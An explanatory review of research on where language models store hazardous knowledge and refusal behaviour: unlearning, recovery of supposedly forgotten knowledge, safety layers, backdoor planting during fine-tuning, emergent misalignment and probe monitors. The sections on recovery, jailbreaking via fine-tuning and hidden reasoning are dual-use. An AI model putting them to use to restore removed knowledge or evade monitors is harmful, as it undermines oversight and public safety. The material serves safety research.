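Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training probes on the activations after every layer, and these picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance. They also ran an automated search for text that would make the model answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B but had still not succeeded after 2,500 on the unlearned version. However, they tried the search with only one question from each of the two fields.

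Both tests also run the question through the scrambled layers. If the scrambling prevents the model from computing an answer, a probe won't find one, but the weights that would have supplied it may be intact. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that it therefore "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They were mainly concerned with companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before releasing a model to users. In that setting, blocking access to the knowledge may be enough.

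Later work supports their doubt. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reaches the conclusion in its title. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tried to undo several kinds of unlearning by removing a single direction from the activations. This substantially raised the WMDP biology scores of models trained with RMU and with a variant of it. If RMU had replaced everything in the stream with c·u, little would have been left to recover, so some of the original information must have remained in the stream along with c·u.

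The same treatment recovered 64% of the lost accuracy for NPO, a method that trains the model to give hazardous text a lower probability. MMLU scores did not change. Removing random directions brought no significant recovery, so the effect was specific to the chosen direction. Two other methods, GradDiff and NPO-ILU, showed no confirmed recovery. They may have removed more of the knowledge, or removing one direction may be the wrong way to undo them.

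An experimenter can sometimes recover supposedly forgotten knowledge with prompts alone, without manipulating the model's activations directly. A Microsoft Research study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), found that models that passed standard tests of forgetting could still give the answers when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), though typical recovery was presumably lower.

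### Removing facts where the model looks them up

In the example with 1,000 doses, unlearning failed because it changed the layer that outputs the doses instead of the one that supplies them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in real models by comparing two ways of choosing which parts to train.

Output tracing methods, such as causal tracing, select the parts of a model that most affect its final answer. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour parts that extract a fact and put it into words, because those affect the output most directly. They instead tried to find the MLPs that look the fact up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes after each layer and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, about 5–25% of the way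 through the models. Output tracing mostly selected later MLPs, although causal tracing also selected some of these early ones, especially in Gemma 2 9B.

Facts from CounterFact had too many possible answers to train a probe, so Guo and colleagues first found the attention heads and MLPs that directly raised the score of the correct answer. They then looked for earlier MLPs that affected the answer through those components, and trained only the earlier MLPs.

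In one experiment, researchers trained models to forget which athletes play basketball while retaining what they knew about athletes in other sports. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer for basketball players, first with the wording used in training and then in multiple-choice form.

| Parts trained | Training wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
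| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching, a faster form of tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After training the parts chosen by attribution patching, the model never answered "basketball" when asked in the original wording, but chose it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. The model still held the fact, and a different question format could retrieve it. Training the lookup MLPs prevented this, but so did training the whole model. Their multiple-choice scores, 11.0% and 19.6%, are both below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. This means the model is avoiding the right answer, so the difference between the two scores is weak evidence of how much knowledge remains.

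The relearning test gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues taught the models false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sports for half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits to the parts chosen by causal tracing, but about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Editing the whole model, randomly chosen parts or all MLPs was competitive with editing the lookup MLPs (the last two comparisons are in the appendix). Tracing to the output clearly made unlearning less robust, but there is weaker evidence that finding the lookup stage makes it more robust than not localising at all.

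If the 20% is plain accuracy, it is below the 33% we would expect from a model that had forgotten the athletes and was guessing among three sports. The model may have resisted relearning because it had learned the false answers well, rather than because it had forgotten the correct ones.

Probes gave more direct evidence about where the original facts remained. After edits to the traced parts, a probe on the early layers could still identify the original sport for nearly every athlete. After edits to the lookup MLPs, it succeeded much less often, and the false sport was readable from the early layers onward. This fits the view that the lookup MLPs supply the fact. It also adds to Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing barely predicts where editing works, by suggesting that the method of localisation matters.

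The division between lookup and extraction is less clear than the example suggests. For a set of CounterFact edits, the parts chosen by causal tracing included 36% of the parameters in the lookup MLPs and 30% of those in the extraction MLPs, so tracing did not simply miss the lookup stage. The relearning test was also uninformative for CounterFact, because no version of the model relearned more than 7%. Guo and colleagues did not test hazardous knowledge, and knowing how to carry out a virology laboratory procedure would draw on many more facts and skills than knowing that an athlete plays basketball.

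### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

According to Ifeng, Shone and Dunlap reached this conclusion by first changing how the models were scored. In the standard test, a model chooses a letter from A to D, and some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of these questions.

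A model can therefore lose the ability to pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question without losing the fact. But the model may also give the correct answer a higher probability because it is worded more naturally than the wrong ones. Running the same test on a model that never saw any hacking material would show how much of the result comes from wording.

The second piece of evidence doesn't have this problem, because it compares each model with itself. In some of the models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers ranked first again. In their companion study, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact in 15 of 18 cases. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to contain the answers to a whole set of questions about hacking. More probably, unlearning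 made them suppress answers that other neurons still supplied.

One of the two main ways the methods did this was to train the model to react to cybersecurity text as if it contained a trigger, which disrupted the model's internal computation. RMU's forget loss also trains the model to do this. According to Ifeng, the methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way.

Other methods blocked the answer near the output. They included gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict hazardous text badly, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, which aims to make unlearning resistant to further training. In these models, the right answer seemed to form about halfway through the layers and then be overridden shortly before the last layer. The training had made a group of neurons that were active on all kinds of text stronger, typically 3 to 50 times stronger and hundreds of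 times stronger in TAR.

For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap also found that unlearning moved the activations on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction. When they removed only that direction, the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Different researchers found a similar result with RMU on the biology questions.

In the other nine models, the correct answer did not usually come first. The training may have deleted the facts, or it may have hidden them from this test too. Deleting them selectively would be difficult because hazardous and harmless knowledge can share neurons. For example, the same neuron adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel.

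### Deciding the location before training

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge instead of removing it afterwards. The simplest way is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier unlearning methods could withstand. Filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

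This result also provides a better standard for judging unlearning than the score expected from guessing. If an unlearned model relearns the topic as slowly as a filtered one, the unlearning has probably worked, but if it relearns much faster, it must have kept something that helps it relearn.

Filtering has drawbacks, however. The developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before training starts, and a chemistry textbook may contain a dangerous paragraph among hundreds of useful pages. A filtered model can't help a vaccine researcher who has a good reason to ask about dangerous viruses. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

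Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), keeps the hazardous text but controls which weights learn from it. In simplified form, the update to weight i on text x is

change in weight i = −learning rate × m_i(x) × (effect of a small change in weight i on the loss)

In ordinary training, m_i(x) is always 1. With gradient routing, when x is hazardous, m_i(x) is 1 for weights in a chosen part of the model and 0 for all others. After training, the developer can delete that part.

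A successor called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) puts each hazardous field into a small removable module during pretraining. According to AE Studio, the company that developed it, a model with one module deleted performs almost identically to a model that never trained on that topic. In the company's tests, fine-tuning did not restore the deleted knowledge, but it brought knowledge removed by a leading unlearning method almost back to its original level. GRAM's advantage also grew with model size.

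Modules also let developers give different users different versions of a model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes research by AE Studio, gives virology as an example of knowledge that can help make either a vaccine or a weapon. The aim is to limit access to such knowledge as precisely as possible while leaving it available to trusted users. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study of modules that developers can switch on or off. If a model's weights are public, anyone could turn the module back on, so the developer would have to delete it before release.

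Choosing in advance where knowledge is stored avoids the hardest part of unlearning. In ordinary pretraining, every text can change every weight, and nothing in the training keeps virology separate from the rest of biology or ensures that each fact is stored only once. Deleting a fact afterwards means finding every path to it, including backups like those Hochman and colleagues found, without damaging other knowledge that uses the same paths. With routing, the developer knows which weights the labelled text changed, because the training rule prevented it from changing any others.

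Labelling mistakes may do less harm with routing than with filtering. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. With routing, a missed document also updates the ordinary weights, but the module may already predict that kind of text well. The document then produces a smaller error, so the ordinary weights change less. This works only if the module is active when the model trains on unlabelled text.

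### What the middle-layer account would predict

If the middle-layer account is right, training the middle layers should be the best way to remove knowledge of a hazardous field. It should do little damage to knowledge of other fields, and the removed knowledge should be hard to recover. Training the late layers should either damage knowledge of all fields about equally or only stop the model from outputting the hazardous knowledge.

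The second prediction has some support. Four of the methods in Shone and Dunlap's study blocked answers near the output, using neurons that respond to all kinds of text, and the answers still formed about halfway through the model. But an answer that is available halfway through may come from much earlier layers. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the MLPs that looked up athletes' sports were in the first quarter of the model's layers, which fits the early-storage account better.

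RMU's success in lowering scores doesn't support either account. The hazardous and ordinary texts used in training determine which field RMU affects, and the chosen layer only has to be one where the residual stream can be disrupted. If the target texts were legal, the same three layers could probably be trained to disrupt answers about law, whether or not they store legal knowledge.

Even if domain knowledge were concentrated in the middle layers, knowing this might not help much with removing it. Training the layers that matter most may be enough to improve a model's medical answers, but removing knowledge of a weapon also means dealing with any weaker paths in other layers, because further training could strengthen them. For removal, a module that contains all of a model's knowledge of a topic, at any depth, is therefore more useful than a region that contains most of it.

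A direct test would apply the same unlearning method to each quarter of the layers separately, once for hazardous biology and once for cybersecurity. The experimenter would adjust the training strength so that every version lost the same amount on MMLU, then retrain each version on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half. Filtered models, which have never seen these facts, would provide a baseline for how quickly a model learns them. If the middle-layer account is right, the versions trained in the middle two quarters should come closest to that baseline in both fields.

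## Can safety behaviour be protected by freezing or training selected layers?

Freezing a band of middle layers during fine-tuning can help a model keep refusing harmful requests. This is only a partial defence, because training the remaining layers can still weaken refusals or add new bad behaviour.

Chat models go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. A hospital that fine-tunes one on medical questions wants to keep this behaviour. But *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on even harmless data can make a model much easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering harmful requests). The paper also describes a trade-off in existing defences, where protecting safety tends to reduce task performance.

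One likely reason fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour is that a training set of ten thousand medical questions with helpful answers contains no refusals. Training therefore doesn't penalise a weight change that makes the model slightly better at medicine but slightly less likely to refuse. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines whether similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety-training data is another cause.

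If refusals depended on one group of layers and medical knowledge on another, the hospital could freeze the first group and train the second. But if both depended mainly on the middle layers, freezing those layers would protect the refusals and also limit how much medicine the model could learn.

### Finding the safety layers

The 2024 paper *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* looked for such a group in two steps. The first compares the residual stream at the last token for pairs of questions. Some pairs contain two ordinary questions, and others contain one ordinary and one malicious question. At each layer,

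gap = average angle for mixed pairs − average angle for ordinary pairs

If the cosine similarity is 0.9 for every ordinary pair and 0.7 for every mixed pair, the angles are about 26° and 46°, a gap of about 20°. In models with safety training, the gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened over a run of layers and then levelled off. Models without safety training showed no gap on the same kinds of question, so differences in vocabulary can't fully explain it.

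In the second step, the researchers multiplied all the weights in a band of layers by a number slightly above or below 1, then counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They moved the edges of the band until scaling it had the largest effect on refusals. The final band was small and in the middle of each model, and they called its layers safety layers.

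The first step shows where the model separates malicious questions from ordinary ones, and the second shows which layers affect how likely it is to refuse. A layer could do one without the other. Scaling a layer also changes everything else it does, so the exact edges of the band are less reliable than its rough position.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also places refusal in the middle of the network, particularly in the MLPs. It compares pairs of models, one with extra safety training and one without. One of the safer models, RealSafe-R1-7B, was trained on about 10,000 harmful questions and 5,000 jailbreak prompts. The test sets include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. On harmful prompts alone, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. In the second pair, the safer model came from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which already refuses many requests.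 Depending on which version the study compared it with, the difference may reflect general instruction tuning as well as safety training.

Studies differ on how deep the safety layers are. Researchers working on defences against jailbreaks in Llama 2 and Mistral found several critical safety layers among the early layers.

### What freezing them does

The safety-layers paper proposed fine-tuning every layer except the safety layers. The researchers tried this with four kinds of training data: ordinary data, data that attacked safety indirectly, openly harmful data, and data that planted a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The partly frozen models gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the tasks.

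The models learned those tasks with a band of middle layers frozen. If the tasks required much new domain knowledge, this would be evidence against a strict version of the middle-layer account. If they mainly required a certain style of answer, we could infer little from the result about where fine-tuning stores new knowledge.

University seminar slides from SKKU, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, list three limitations of the paper: it tested few models, relied on a private dataset of only 721 items, and didn't test the models against strong and varied jailbreaks. The last is the most serious for anyone who wants to use the method, because a model may refuse a plain request for bomb instructions but answer the same request when it is presented as part of a story.

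Training the other layers can also undo the effect of a frozen layer. Suppose a model refuses whenever a "refuse" score in the stream is above 2 after the last layer, and layer 14 adds 3 to that score for harmful requests. The hospital freezes layer 14. None of the hospital's training examples calls for a refusal, so layer 25 might learn to subtract 2 from the score on every prompt. A harmful request would then end with a score of 1, and the model would answer it, even though layer 14 still adds 3. Training could also change layer 5 so that layer 14 no longer receives the information it uses to detect harmful requests.

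Anyone who has the weights and wants to remove the model's refusals can unfreeze the layers, so the method is best suited to preventing accidental damage by people who want to keep the model safe. It could also help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, since the company decides which layers to train.

### The layers that learn wanted and unwanted behaviour

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) looked for important layers before fine-tuning and without using the fine-tuning data. They used CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of activations group the same texts, to find the layers where a model's representation changes sharply.

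A set of texts might be half medical and half legal, with half of each field worded as questions and half as commands. If one layer separates the texts only by field and the next only by wording, the CKA between the two layers is 0, and the second would count as critical. If the second layer instead separates the texts only by field too, CKA is 1, even if that layer rotates or lengthens all the vectors equally.

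Fine-tuning most affected the layers with the sharpest shifts, and these layers were the same across tasks in a given model. Training these critical layers reduced the loss more than training other layers, so they are promising places to teach a domain.

They also turned out to be good places to plant a backdoor. Liu and colleagues report that freezing them lowered the success of backdoor attacks by up to 40%, which appears to mean percentage points. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

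| Layers frozen during training | Backdoor attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3% |
| Non-critical layers | 31.3% |
| Critical layers | 17.0% |

Freezing the critical layers cut the success rate by 37.3 points, or about two thirds, while freezing non-critical layers cut it by 23 points. If the two groups were the same size, more than half of the protection came from training fewer layers, and the other 14.3 points came from the choice of layers.

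Together, the two findings mean the hospital faces a trade-off. Training the critical layers teaches the model medicine efficiently, along with anything harmful in the data, while freezing them makes the model resist the harmful material but may reduce how much medicine it learns. Pang and colleagues' LS-LoRA chooses layers by a similar rule, training those that most change the direction of the residual stream. But they didn't test refusals, and their measure can pick a layer that rotates every vector in the same way, a change CKA would ignore.

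A fair comparison of backdoor rates needs versions of the model that have learned the same amount of medicine. Refusals should be tested separately, because a model could fail to learn a backdoor and still stop refusing harmful requests.

### Misaligning a model through one layer

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built small, controlled examples of this by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The models then gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions about other subjects.

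For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a LoRA of rank 1 in a single layer was enough. Turner and colleagues attached it to the MLP's down matrix in layer 24 of 48, a relative depth of 0.5. With a rank of 1, LoRA's two matrices are just two vectors, a and b, and the MLP's output becomes

Wx + s(a · x)b

where x holds the neuron activations and s is a constant. The product a · x is a single number, so all the adapter can do is add more or less of one fixed vector, b, to the stream. It has fewer than 19,000 trained numbers in a model with about 14 billion.

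This shows that adding a vector at layer 24 is enough to cause bad behaviour, but not that bad behaviour is normally stored there. Harmful training can therefore work by changing very little of the model. Freezing the safety layers would protect against this only if no unfrozen layer could add a vector with the same effect, which is hard to guarantee.

In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained the same model with nine rank-1 adapters. Six contributed to general misbehaviour, while two specialised in the subject of the training data. The bad medical advice and the wider misbehaviour were therefore partly separate, but the difference was in the vector each adapter added. The researchers also extracted a "misalignment direction" from one model's activations and used it to suppress misbehaviour in other models,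 including some trained on different datasets. If the harmful part of an update is a direction that many layers can produce, a band of layers is probably too coarse a unit for protecting safety behaviour.

### Reusing neurons from pretraining

Adding one vector could change so much because the model already has features for later layers to respond to. In the first case study of their November 2026 post, Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had backdoors, emergent misalignment, or a trait picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output (subliminal learning).

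Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a new behaviour by making an existing neuron active in new situations. For example, a neuron that pretraining made useful for writing a villain's dialogue could become active when a patient asks for advice. The weights would change only slightly, in whichever layer contains that neuron.

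Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* describes a similar pattern for refusals. The researchers found neurons associated with refusing by comparing activations on contrasting prompts; for some behaviours, eight pairs of prompts were enough. Steering these neurons changed behaviour in the chat models but had little effect in the base models. They suggest that the structure is already present after pretraining, and that alignment training connects it to the decision to refuse.

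This could be consistent with the safety-layers paper, even though that paper found no gap between malicious and ordinary questions in models without safety training. It compared whole activation vectors, and a few neurons could distinguish the questions in a base model without noticeably changing the angle between vectors of several thousand numbers. Safety training might then amplify the distinction in the middle layers and make the gap visible.

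Because of this reuse, the most useful thing to freeze may be the connection between recognising harm and refusing, whichever layers it runs through. Reuse also helps auditors, because knowing what a neuron did in the base model makes it easier to explain why it changed. Shone and Dunlap used their comparison to build methods that find a hidden behaviour from the weights.

These methods may work less well on a real medical model. Models trained on one narrow kind of text carry unusually clear traces of it in their activations, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removes most of those traces.

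### Protecting directions instead of layers

Several newer defences restrict how fine-tuning can change the weights, but don't choose a band of layers in advance. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one and call the difference the alignment direction. They found that changes at right angles to this direction quickly damaged safety, so their method penalises such changes. For example, if a model had two weights and an alignment direction of (1, 0), the method would penalise the 0.5 in an update of (0.2, 0.5) and leave the 0.2 alone.

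CAFT works on activations. The experimenter finds a direction v, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept, and removes it from the stream throughout training:

h_new = h − (h · v)v

For example, removing the direction v = (0, 1) from h = (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). While the direction is missing, training can't use that concept to reduce the loss, so it must fit the data another way. According to MATS, a research programme in AI alignment, CAFT cut misaligned responses tenfold with the same training data, and the models still performed as well on the narrow task. This is better evidence than any freezing experiment here that a model can learn a task without the misbehaviour that usually comes with it. However, the method requires someone to identify the unwanted concept first.

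Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) return to selecting layers, but do so after training. Their method, SPLoRA, fine-tunes a model with LoRA and then removes LoRA's additions from the layers where they weaken safety. Removing BA from W + BA restores a layer's original weights exactly, so the hospital wouldn't have to predict before training which layers will be affected. It would still have to check that the model has kept its medical knowledge, because the remaining additions were trained together with the ones removed.

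### Where to put safety training

A developer who wants to add refusals, rather than preserve existing ones as the hospital does, could reasonably start by training the middle layers. The safety-layers results and *Localizing Safety Alignment* both support this choice. So do Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, in which models learned policies readily when the late layers were trained, but were better at applying them only where appropriate when the middle layers were trained. This selectivity is very important in medicine, because a model that refuses every question about fatal doses would fail a nurse who needs to know what dose of morphine would be fatal for a 60 kg patient.

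The critical layers are a more doubtful choice. They learn quickly, so refusals should be easy to teach there, but later training affects them most, so the refusals might also be lost first. Spreading the safety training over more layers could make it last longer, as backup paths do for facts, but none of these studies tested that. Developers can test it by training several versions, each with its safety training in a different set of layers, giving them all the same medical fine-tuning, and then counting refusals on harmful and harmless prompts.

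Freezing or training parts smaller than whole layers may do less harm to a model's other abilities. NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses* reports that Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim identified components critical for safe answers and used them to improve safety with little loss of performance.

### Where a monitor should read

A probe can look for signs of harm inside a model while the model runs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why this has become more urgent at Anthropic. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

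The best depth for a probe depends on what it must detect. For harmful requests, the safety-layers results suggest probing just after the layers where the model begins to represent malicious and ordinary questions differently. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* finds the layers most sensitive to safety and uses their activations to identify training examples that would weaken a model's refusals, including examples that look harmless. A hospital could remove those examples and then train whichever layers learn medicine best.

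A monitor for unspoken plans may need to read other layers or token positions. Gurnee and colleagues' readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest the middle and upper layers. But a plan may form only while the model is writing its answer, well after the last token of the request, so the token positions the probe covers could matter as much as the layer.

Using individual neurons to detect harmful text is a simple starting point because it requires no training. Shone and Dunlap found that this generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A hospital with labelled examples should therefore train probes at several depths and compare them on text that wasn't used in training.

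Fine-tuning can also break a working probe. Activations drift more in later layers, so a probe trained before the medical fine-tuning is more likely to fail in a late layer than in a middle one. Freezing the layer it reads doesn't prevent this if the layers below have changed. But if fine-tuning mostly cuts the connection between recognising harm and refusing, which is consistent with Nous Research's account, a probe could still flag a harmful request that the model no longer refuses. The hospital can check this by running the old probe on the fine-tuned model, using harmful requests that only the original model refused.
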